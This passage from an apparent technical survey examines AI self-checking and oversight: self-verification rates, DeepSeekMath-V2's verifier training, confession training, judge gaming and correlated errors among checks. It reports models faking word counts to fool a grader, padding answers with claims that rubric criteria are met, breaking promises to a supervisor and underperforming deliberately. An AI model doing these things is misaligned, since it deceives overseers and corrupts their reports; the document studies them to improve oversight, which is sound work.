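SCoRe is now mainly of historical interest. It trained models to correct an answer once, and only when given a second prompt. Later reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write out long chains of reasoning before they answer and often recheck their steps. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Verification Dilemma* that reinforcement learning greatly increased this habit, which models already showed occasionally. Rewarding correct final answers is enough to encourage any checking that leads to them.

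When reasoning models check their own work, they usually change nothing. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems and marked each point where a model reached a possible answer. Over 90% of the reflections after such a point confirmed the answer, and mostly under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. This extra reasoning made up 17 to 48% of the models' output and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Long and colleagues found that 85 to 95% of rechecks of intermediate steps only confirmed them. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1's checks after answering corrected only five failed answers, all by changing the formatting.

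The checks may still be useful despite these figures. Confirming a right answer is the correct result, and Kang and colleagues counted only what happened after the first possible answer, so they missed any errors the model caught before then. They also fine-tuned two small models on reasoning that stopped after either one or six possible answers. Training on the longer reasoning improved final accuracy by about 4 points, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers rather than, as one would expect, from catching more mistakes.

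### DeepSeekMath-V2: training the verdict

Rewarding a model for correct final answers can't teach it to judge proofs, because a proof has no final answer to check and faulty reasoning can still lead to a correct result. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek built a three-part system to train a model to write proofs and grade them.

The researchers began with a verifier, a model that lists a proof's flaws and scores it 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). They gathered 17,503 problems, had a model write proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample. They trained the verifier by rewarding it more the closer its score was to the mathematician's.

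This left the verifier free to invent flaws as long as it gave a bad proof the right score. The researchers therefore had mathematicians rate the verifier's analyses too, and used these ratings to train a meta-verifier, which judges whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. When they included the meta-verifier's rating in the verifier's reward, the average quality of the analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The verifier's scores remained as accurate as before.

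The third part is the proof writer. At first it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws in them. In training, it had to follow each proof with a self-assessment in the verifier's format, and it earned:

*reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score*

The verifier supplied the proof score. The self-assessment score depended on how close the writer's own score was to the verifier's, and on whether the writer's analysis of its proof was accurate. If a proof was fatally flawed, the writer could score up to 0.24 for reporting the flaw, but nothing for calling the proof perfect. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment could score up to 1. The writer therefore did best by finding and fixing flaws before it submitted the proof.

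This system initially relied on the mathematicians' scores, but automatic labels replaced them entirely in the last two rounds of training. As the proofs became harder to grade, the researchers had the verifier analyse each one many times and had the meta-verifier check any flaws it reported. A proof received full marks if no analysis found a flaw that the meta-verifier confirmed. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks. But if the verifier can't detect a certain kind of error, repeating the analysis won't reveal it, and proofs containing that error enter the next round of training labelled as correct.

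The finished model wrote, graded and revised its own proofs. It started with 64 proofs per problem, analysed each one 64 times, and continued for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 analyses. Mathematicians then judged the best proofs. The model fully solved 5 of 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, 4 of 6 from China's 2024 olympiad, and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates. It scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human score was 90.

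### Confessions: a separate reward for honesty

A grader that rewards an agent's final message for being correct and helpful may also reward a message that only sounds correct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty separately. After answering, the model is told to write a "confession" that lists the instructions it should have followed, whether it followed each one, and anything it was unsure about. A second model grades the confession only for honesty. This grade doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that admits to cheating keeps any reward it got by cheating.

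In one example, the user requests a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts are wrong. In its confession, it reports that it failed to meet this requirement.

The grader that scores a model's confession isn't told whether the model really broke an instruction. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why they expect honest confessions anyway. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt passes the tests 10% of the time and a trick passes 50% of the time. The trick then earns more reward on average. Lying about it afterwards might also fool the confession's grader half the time, but a model that confesses can easily show how the trick worked, and the grader can easily confirm it. An honest confession earns more reward than a lie as long as it convinces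 the grader more than half the time.

OpenAI tested this reasoning by deliberately using a grader that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool it with false word counts in its answers, so the grader caught fewer and fewer violations. The same grader scored the confessions, yet these became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its violations. This is good evidence that a weak grader can still train a model to report honestly if the truth is easy to demonstrate.

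OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, it broke an instruction without confessing in 4.4% of all cases, including those where it followed instructions. If it broke instructions a fifth of the time, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations. Barak and colleagues found that further training made most confessions to bad behaviour more explicit, but confessions appeared to get worse on a test of deliberate underperformance, where the model often admitted giving wrong answers without admitting why.

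The separate reward may be important. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), a model prompted for a structured self-report, with no training for honesty, wrote one that mirrored its answer. The comparison is imperfect because the model wrote that report together with the answer rather than afterwards. Confession training also changes the weights the model uses for its ordinary work, so it could make the model worse at that work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training honest reporting into add-on weights that are inactive while the model writes its main answer.

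According to OpenAI, nearly all the missed confessions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. This is a serious limitation for coding agents. The agent that wrote the faulty log pattern was not hiding anything, so it would report in its confession that it had extracted the date from every line with an IP address, and it would cite its six passing tests. A grader with only the transcript would have little reason to object, because the IP address comes first in all ten of the transcript's log lines.

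### When only a model's opinion supplies the reward

A model's claim of success is much harder to check than its admission of a violation. If a judge gives credit for the claim, the model learns to make it.

In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen team trained a model to simulate the environments that agents work in. For example, given a terminal command, it predicts what the terminal would print. Another model scored these predictions on five criteria. The simulator learned to raise its scores without making its predictions more accurate, by inserting assurances such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" or repeating key terms from the scoring model's instructions. An agent that practised in such a simulator could learn from successes that would not have happened on a real computer.

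The team's main remedy was to add an external check. For some of the predictions, a program marked the output right or wrong, which praise couldn't influence. The team combined the judge's scores with the program's results in a ratio of nine to one. They also hid the simulator's reasoning from the judge and had it require exact matches where the output was predictable.

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how large the effect can become. They trained small models to answer science questions, with a judge scoring each answer against a list of criteria. On a question that required a physics derivation, an answer that merely described the derivation and added "The response meets the rubric criteria" received a perfect score, while one with equations received 0.648. By the end of this training run, 75.2% of the answers contained suspicious claims like this. When the same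 judge regraded those answers with an instruction to ignore such claims, the run's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

The same researchers largely avoided this failure in another model, which had first learned from feedback that a larger model gave on its answers, instead of from finished answers written to satisfy the criteria. Only 1.7% of its answers contained suspicious claims, and regrading barely changed its score. Whether a model fails this way also depends on the judge. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier assistant, SALMON, that learned to append praise of its own answers, but also cites an experiment in which canned persuasive answers with no content won less than 1% of comparisons.

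Tuning a judge to agree with people helps less than it may seem to. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 cases used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. A program automatically improving another model's prompt then found words that the judge scored highly and filled every answer with them.

### Models that act on what they believe the grader rewards

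Beyond particular tricks, a model may learn a general habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing that, even when its developers or users want something else. This is hard to detect by observing the model, because it behaves as intended whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models care about what the grader rewards or what their developers want. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a capability-only training run with no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. If a model cares only about what its developers want, the copy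 told that leadership wants honesty should be the more honest one.

In one test, the agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for the task. A version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For one from early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. A test about falsifying reports showed a similar pattern. Later versions also sided with the grader more often on harmless questions of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, while conflicts between other authorities produced little change.

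The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in other ways, but separate results point in the same direction. Another group had trained the open model gpt-oss-120b in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. In one of the style tests, the grader's supposed preference shifted this model's behaviour by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. *Physics of RL* offers a possible explanation using a toy mathematical model, in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. This is because pleasing the grader works in every environment, while a trick that works in one may fail in the next.

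For self-grading, the 9% is as important as the 87%. A model that believes the grader rewards honesty may well report honestly, and confession training relies on this. But that honesty could depend on the belief, and the model might stop reporting honestly if it concludes that the grader rewards finishing the task.

### How much outside checking could training replace?

The best argument for training is that a model that graded its own work well would need much less checking. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks and gets 200 wrong. A user who can't tell which ones has to check all 1,000. If the agent flagged 180 of the wrong ones and mistakenly flagged 40 of the right ones, the user could check those 220 and accept the other 780, of which only 20 would be wrong. The model is also well placed to grade its own work because, as Barak and colleagues point out, it can draw on internal processing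 that an outside reader can't see, including reasoning it never wrote down.

DeepSeekMath-V2 comes closest to this. Shao and colleagues report that its proofs for the problems it fully solved passed all 64 of its own analyses, and that when it fell short it could usually identify the real flaws. However, it fell short on only four of the 24 problems in the three competitions, which is a small sample for estimating how often it would certify a wrong proof. On 31 further olympiad problems, the proofs it rated highest scored well above its average. The verifier used in its training assigned those scores, so they show that the model and the verifier agree but don't establish that their judgments are correct.

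A difference between code and proofs also limits how far the result applies. A written proof contains everything a checker needs to judge it, but whether the log pattern works depends on lines the agent never read. Training in honest self-assessment would not give the agent the contents of those lines. At best, it could teach the agent to read more of the log before certifying anything.

The user in the example also needs to know that only 20 of the 780 accepted tasks are wrong. The agent can't supply that number because it judged all 780 correct. Someone else has to estimate it by checking a random sample, and do so again after each new round of training, since training changes both the mistakes a model makes and the ones it notices.

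## Theory: when a second look helps and what an independent check adds

Whether a second look at an agent's work does more good than harm depends on a few rates that a user can estimate from a sample of finished tasks. The same simple arithmetic shows why a check that shares the agent's blind spots is less useful than its error rate suggests.

### When a review pass raises accuracy

Let *a* be the share of tasks the agent gets right before review, *f* the fix rate and *b* the break rate. After a review pass, the right work consists of everything that was right and survived, plus everything that was wrong and got fixed:

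*accuracy after review = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f*

Review therefore helps only if it fixes more tasks than it breaks, so (1 − *a*)*f* must exceed *ab*. The table applies this condition to two agents that each complete 100 tasks, using an invented reviewer that fixes 30% of wrong work and breaks 10% of right work.

| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Right before review | 60 | 90 |
| Fixed by the reviewer | 12 of 40 | 3 of 10 |
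| Broken by the reviewer | 6 of 60 | 9 of 90 |
| Right after review | 66 | 84 |

The same reviewer helps the weaker agent but harms the stronger one, because the stronger agent leaves fewer mistakes to fix and more correct work to break. For review to help at a fix rate of 0.3, the break rate must stay below 0.2 for the weaker agent and below about 0.033 for the stronger one. A review step that improved an older model's results can therefore worsen those of a newer, stronger model.

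If the rates stay constant, repeated review moves accuracy toward *f*/(*f* + *b*), which is 75% for this reviewer, regardless of the starting accuracy. Over three passes, the weaker agent rises from 60% to 66%, 70% and 72%, while the stronger one falls from 90% to 84%, 80% and 78%. A single pass helps any agent below this break-even point and harms any agent above it. For Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition maths, the fix and break rates given earlier imply a break-even point of about 25% before SCoRe training and 88% after it.

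In practice, the fix and break rates change between passes. The mistakes that remain after one pass are mostly those the reviewer failed to notice, so the fix rate falls. The break rate may fall too, since a reviewer that left correct work unchanged once will probably do so again. Accuracy could therefore settle at a different level than constant rates would predict, but the arithmetic gives no reason to expect it to approach 100%.

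Each rate also has two parts. To fix a mistake, the reviewer has to notice it and then repair it, so a reviewer that notices 60% of wrong work and repairs half of what it notices has a fix rate of 30%. To break something, it has to raise a false alarm and then make a harmful change. If an outside verdict reliably identifies the right work, nobody reopens that work, so the break rate is zero and any repair is a gain. This is why the early experiments reported larger gains when an answer key picked out the wrong answers. A reviewer that reports problems without changing the files doesn't break anything either, but then somebody has to sort the real problems from the false alarms.

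### Retrying until a check accepts

Instead of repairing rejected work, a harness can discard it and have the agent start again until a check accepts the result. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is right, *u* the false-alarm rate (the share of right work that the check rejects) and *v* the false-pass rate (the share of wrong work that it accepts). An attempt is both right and accepted with probability *p*(1 − *u*), and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − *p*)*v*. So:

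*share of accepted work that is right = p(1 − u) / (p(1 − u) + (1 − p)v)*

The number of retries doesn't appear in this formula. More attempts make the check more likely to accept something, but whatever it accepts is just as likely to be wrong. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made this argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* about programs that have to pass a set of tests. If some wrong programs pass the tests, accuracy has a limit that no amount of computing can raise.

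Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact probability of ending up with a right answer within *N* attempts if the attempts at a given task are independent. It is the share above multiplied by 1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*, where *s* is the chance that the check accepts any one attempt. As *N* grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the probability approaches the share.

The ceiling is much lower for hard tasks than for easy ones. Stroebl and colleagues use simplified numbers to describe how Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, performs on HumanEval. The model gets an easy task right 87% of the time and a hard one 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones.

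- On an easy task, 100 attempts produce 87 right programs and about 3 wrong ones that pass, so 96% of the accepted programs are right.
- On a hard task, 100 attempts produce 13 right programs and about 22 wrong ones that pass, so only 37% of the accepted programs are right.

In this example, 58% of the tasks are easy and 42% are hard. One attempt at each of 100 tasks gives about 56 correct programs, 11 incorrect programs that pass the tests, and 33 rejected programs, 27 of them on hard tasks. If the model retries the rejected tasks until a program passes for each one, it adds about 16 correct programs and 17 incorrect ones. The share of accepted programs that are correct drops from 84% to 72%, even though that share stays the same for any given task, because most of the retried tasks are hard.

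Whether the retries were worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If it does as much harm as a right one does good, the retries did slightly more harm than good. Stroebl and colleagues also measured this on HumanEval with four models, ignoring the cost of computing. When a false pass did four times as much harm as a right program did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for every model. When the harm was great enough, the best number was zero.

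The formula is easier to use in terms of odds:

*odds that accepted work is right = odds before the check × (1 − u)/v*

An acceptance multiplies the odds that the work is right by (1 − *u*)/*v*. In the HumanEval example this multiplier is 4, which turns odds of 13 to 87 on a hard task into 52 to 87. If a check accepts right and wrong work equally often, the multiplier is 1 and an acceptance leaves the odds unchanged.

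An agent's decision to submit its work can be a check that gives no information about whether the work is correct. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a model that submitted work in all of its trials but solved the task in only 44% of them. Because the model always submitted, the chance of success given a submission was also 44%.

The multiplier also depends on which model's mistakes the check has to catch. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by the weak model Vicuna-7B, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. This is probably because a stronger model's mistakes are subtler. GPT-4o's accepted programs can still be more reliable, because so few of its programs are wrong. Suppose Vicuna got 10% of its programs right and GPT-4o 85%. Then 88% of Vicuna's accepted programs and 95% of GPT-4o's would be right. But a user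 who measured the tests' false-pass rate on Vicuna's mistakes would badly underestimate the rate for GPT-4o's.

False alarms matter less when the agent can easily try again. When it has only one attempt, they can make a check worse than no check. In Iyengar's example from SWE-bench Verified, a language model estimated how likely each patch was to be right. With one patch per task, discarding those rated below 50% lowered the share of tasks solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of the discarded patches were correct.

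### Two checks with the same blind spots

How much a second check helps depends on how often it misses the same faulty patches as the first. Suppose a critic and a test suite each miss 20% of faulty patches. Out of 100 faulty patches, the critic misses 20. If the test suite's misses are independent of the critic's, it misses a fifth of those 20, so 4 get past both. If both checks rest on the same misreading of the request, the test suite may miss all 20.

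Between these extremes, the result depends on the correlation *ρ* between the two checks' misses. If each check misses a share *m* of the faults, then:

*share that both miss = m² + ρ × m(1 − m)*

If the critic and the test suite each miss 20% of faults (*m* = 20%), the share that both miss is 4% when the correlation between their misses is 0, 12% when it is 0.5 and 20% when it is 1. To judge the value of the test suite, the user needs to know what share of the faults missed by the critic it would catch. Its catch rate on faults in general can be misleadingly high.

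Two checks can have correlated misses even if they share only the task. Suppose half of all faults are obvious and every check catches them, while the other half are obscure and each check misses 40% of those. Each check then misses 20% of all faults. If the checks miss obscure faults independently of each other, both miss 16% of the obscure faults. That is 8% of all faults, twice the 4% predicted by multiplying the two overall miss rates.

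The same problem limits what a user can gain by polling several judges. Iyengar used the verdicts of eight language models on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight models. Iyengar compared the verdict of one randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge. The vote raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. The multiplier fell from 1.84 to 1.79, so pooled over all the problems, acceptance by the vote was slightly weaker evidence that an answer was right than acceptance by one judge.

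Voting reinforces the majority verdict, so it helps when most judges recognise wrong answers. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, judging each answer nine times instead of once cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and increased the acceptance of right ones by 7%. With 64 candidate answers to choose from, the share of questions answered correctly rose by 4.8 percentage points.

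On other tasks, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

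### Programs and models that fail together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from the same specification. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the output that most of them agree on. If the versions fail independently, two of them will almost never be wrong at once. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 was using two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, with a backup procedure in case they disagreed.

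Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its outputs with those of a carefully tested reference program.

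Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Judging by the study's test statistic, independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found affected more than one program, and these shared faults turned up at both universities. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of the two. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but fails in borderline cases because the computer rounds numbers. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem might simply be harder and lead different people to make the same mistakes.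 They didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

They cautioned that the result came from one small application, written mostly by people with little professional experience. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than calculations that assume independence predict, not that it is useless.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to coding agents in 69 combinations of harness, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200-case entry test. On a million further cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Changing the language or the harness often made no difference. Many of the failing programs contained the same geometrical mistake. They had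 to find the smallest circle around three points but computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger.

Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all the failures in the experiment. Two correct programs could outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because a majority vote can't remove a mistake that two of the three programs share.

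In a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 contest problems in five programming languages. Voting among five programs raised the average share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, and the figure dropped to 24% when all five came from the same model. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or for an unconventional solution hardly changed which tests the programs failed. Changing the model therefore varies the mistakes more than changing the prompt does.

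A reviewer, though, judges the first program instead of writing a second. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied how shared mistakes affect such judgements. They compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

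Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. The grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked their wrong answers as right when it had made the same mistake. The overstatement was largest for models from the same company as the grader.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias when models graded free-text answers without a key. The judge Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. Across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for differences in accuracy.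 They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

These two studies used exam questions and models from 2025 or earlier, so their figures don't carry over to code review by current agents. Some of the agreement may also come from errors in the answer keys, since accurate models will all be marked wrong on a question whose key is wrong. The studies of program failures are less affected by this problem, and they reach a similar conclusion.

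### Five things a check can share with the author

Calling a check "independent" is vague, because a check can be separate from the agent in one way and not in another. Five things matter most:

- The conversation. A check in the same session sees the reasoning that led to the mistake. It may also be more lenient because the work appears as the model's own, which is known as self-attribution bias.
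- The model. A new session removes the conversation, but the weights are the same, and so is the tendency to make certain mistakes and overlook others.
- The evidence. A critic that reads only the first ten lines of the log has no more reason than the agent to suspect that a date can come before an IP address.
- The criterion. If the agent tells the critic to confirm that the pattern matches "an IP address followed by a date", the critic can do so perfectly and still approve the faulty pattern.
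- A stake in the verdict, or power over it. An agent that can edit a failing test, or stop after ignoring a critic's findings, has power over the verdict. A reviewer has a stake in it if approvals earn a reward or rejections mean more work.

Other professions have rules for most of these kinds of independence. In the engineering standard IEEE 1012, technical independence means that the reviewers took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem, which covers the conversation and much of the criterion. Managerial independence means that they decide what to examine and how, and can report their findings without the developers' approval. This covers the evidence and the power over the verdict. Financial independence means that the developers don't control the reviewers' budget.

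The National Academies warn that tight budgets and deadlines can lead managers to cut independent checks when the risk of undiscovered errors warrants more of them. A coding agent's harness can create the same pressure if it gives the critic only the time or money the agent has left.

Accountants face a related problem, since they can be asked to audit figures they helped prepare. IFAC's *International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* requires them to identify, evaluate and address threats to principles such as objectivity. One is the self-review threat, the danger that accountants won't properly examine an earlier judgement on which their present work relies. It applies even if a colleague at the same firm made that judgement. The code separately lists self-interest, where the accountant has a stake in the verdict, and intimidation, where someone else has power over it.

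None of these rules fully covers a reviewer that is a copy of the author. Two sessions of one model have identical weights, so they are more alike than two engineers who went to the same university. A fresh session might count as technically independent because it took no part in the development, but it can repeat the author's mistakes more closely than a human colleague would. The accountants' rule comes closer because it applies to the firm as well as the individual. The nearest equivalent for coding agents would be to treat all sessions of a model, and perhaps all models from one company, as a single reviewer.

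The table shows what six kinds of check usually share with the agent whose work they examine. A proof checker is a program that tests each step of a formal proof against fixed logical rules.

| Check | Conversation | Model | Evidence | Criterion | Stake or power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review in the same session | Shared | Shared | Shared, unless the agent gathers more | Shared | Shared |
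| Fresh-context review by the same model | Separate | Shared | The same files, perhaps new test runs | The same request, read by the same model | Depends on who can overrule the review |
| Review by another model | Separate | Separate, but with overlapping mistakes | The same files, perhaps new test runs | The same request, read by a different model | Depends on who can overrule the review |
| Hidden tests | Separate | Separate, if people wrote the tests | Separate | The test writer's reading of the request | Separate, if the agent can't reach the tests |
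| Proof checker | Separate | Separate | The agent's own proof | Shared, if the agent wrote the statement to be proved | Separate |
| Outside auditor | Separate | Separate, if the auditor is a person | The auditor's choice | The auditor's choice | Separate, if the developer doesn't control the auditor's pay |

The proof checker almost never accepts a proof that fails to establish its statement, so its false-pass rate on that question is close to zero. But the statement may not cover everything the user needs. Suppose the agent states that its pattern returns the date on every line where an IP address comes before a date. The statement is true and the checker accepts the proof, but the pattern still fails on lines where the date comes first. The user would have to write, or at least read, the statement for the proof to be good evidence that the pattern does what they need.

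The best way to improve a check therefore depends on what caused the mistake. If an agent writes a faulty pattern for extracting dates from a log because it has seen only ten lines, a more expensive model that reads the same ten lines may well approve it. The original agent, in its original session, would probably notice the fault if a script listed every line that contains a date but that the pattern doesn't match. If the agent instead misunderstood what the user meant by a date, more log lines would not help, and only a check with a separate criterion would.

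Separation also has drawbacks. An auditor with no access to the conversation may not know, for example, that the user agreed to ignore dates before 2020, and could report a fault where there is none. A reviewer from a weaker model makes different mistakes from the agent's, but also more of them. Independence reduces the overlap between the agent's errors and the reviewer's, but this helps little if the reviewer makes very many errors.

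### When checking is easier than producing

A defender of self-review can reply that a check doesn't have to be independent to be useful, because recognising a mistake is often easier than avoiding it. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but confirming that 83 and 97 are right takes one multiplication. That multiplication is good evidence for the answer even when the same person does both steps, with the same blind spots.

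A dependent check adds information whenever it accepts right work more often than wrong work, which makes the multiplier in the earlier formula greater than 1. Its value depends on how well it detects the author's mistakes that remain after any earlier checks have removed the obvious ones. In the Self-Refine experiments, ChatGPT approved its own maths answers so readily that its approval raised the chance that an answer was right from 75% to at most 80%.

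*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes* reviewed research published up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone gets models to improve their answers to general tasks. It identified finding the mistakes as the bottleneck. Self-correction worked when the task came with reliable outside feedback, or when the answer split into parts that were easier to check than the whole. For example, a model asked for ten novelists born in Boston may list some who were born elsewhere, but get the birthplaces right when it considers each name separately. Newer models may be able to correct their mistakes on more tasks, since training can improve how well a model finds them.

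The reply is therefore strongest when a check replaces a difficult judgement with a simpler or more mechanical step. Code allows many such checks. An agent that can't tell by reading whether a program handles empty files can run it on one. An agent that has to make a slow function faster can keep the old version and compare the two on thousands of inputs, without working out any expected results by hand. The reply is much weaker when the check requires the same judgement as the work did. Deciding whether six dates for six lines is good enough takes the same knowledge of the log as writing the pattern did.

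A dependent check is also more useful for finding a fault than for certifying that none remains. If a critic reports that the pattern returns nothing on `2026-03-14 login from 10.0.0.7`, anyone can confirm it by running the pattern on that line, whether the critic was a person, another model or the agent itself. If the critic reports no faults, the user has to rely on the critic's ability to find them. Suppose an agent gets 90% of its tasks right and its critic never raises a false alarm. If the critic shares most of the agent's blind spots and finds only 30% of the faulty work, a report of no faults raises the chance that the work is right from 90% to 93%. If the critic finds 80%, the chance rises to 98%.

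## Experiments in which a model judges its own answers without new evidence

When an agent rereads its finished code without running it, the result depends on whether the model can recognise its own mistakes. Researchers have mostly studied this ability with exam questions and puzzles, which have known answers. The early results were discouraging, but newer models do better, especially when answers are easy to check.

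### Gains that depended on an answer key

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues repeated some early experiments that reported large gains. They used arithmetic word problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA). The model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, for at most two rounds. In one version, as in the earlier work, the researchers used an answer key to stop the process as soon as the answer was right. In the other, the model decided whether to keep its answer.

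| Model and questions | First answer | After review, with the key | After two reviews, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

When an answer key determines which answers a model revises, improvement from guessing can look like self-correction. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. If GPT-3.5 had randomly picked an untried option each time its answer didn't match the key, two rounds would have fixed half of its mistakes and raised its accuracy to about 88%. It reached 89.7% by reviewing its answers instead.

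Without the answer key, accuracy fell in all six cases. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the arithmetic problems, but when it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right one wrong than to fix a wrong one. Its accuracy probably fell so sharply on CommonSenseQA because the wrong options often look relevant to the question, and a request for review can push the model towards one of them.

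The wording of the review prompt affected how much accuracy fell. Llama-2 got 62.0% of the arithmetic problems right at first, and after one review it got 43.5%, 46.5% or 58.0%, depending on which of three prompts the researchers used. None of the prompts improved accuracy for Llama-2 or GPT-4-Turbo. The samples for every model except GPT-3.5 were small (200 questions, or 100 for HotpotQA), so a drop of two points could be chance. GPT-4 got 13 fewer of the 200 arithmetic questions right after review.

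Huang and colleagues found two more problems with the earlier evidence. One was that reviewing takes extra model calls, which a user could put toward something else. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated each arithmetic problem, they produced nine responses per problem and got 83.0% of the problems right. Taking the most common answer from nine separate attempts got 88.2% right.

The other problem was a weak initial prompt. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write text that used every word on a list, but the feedback prompt described the task better than the initial prompt did. With those prompts, reviewing the draft raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When the researchers put the better instructions into the initial prompt, the first draft scored 81.8 and reviewing it lowered the score to 75.1.

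In their survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes*, Kamoi and colleagues found similar faults across the literature. For example, some studies of harmful text didn't ask the model for harmless text until it reviewed its answer. They consider a test fair only if the first answer is the best the model can give with the resources available. Self-correction that runs code generally meets this standard, because an interpreter can't do much to improve a program before the model has written one. Self-correction with a search engine often fails it, because the model could have searched before answering.

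### Finding a mistake and fixing it

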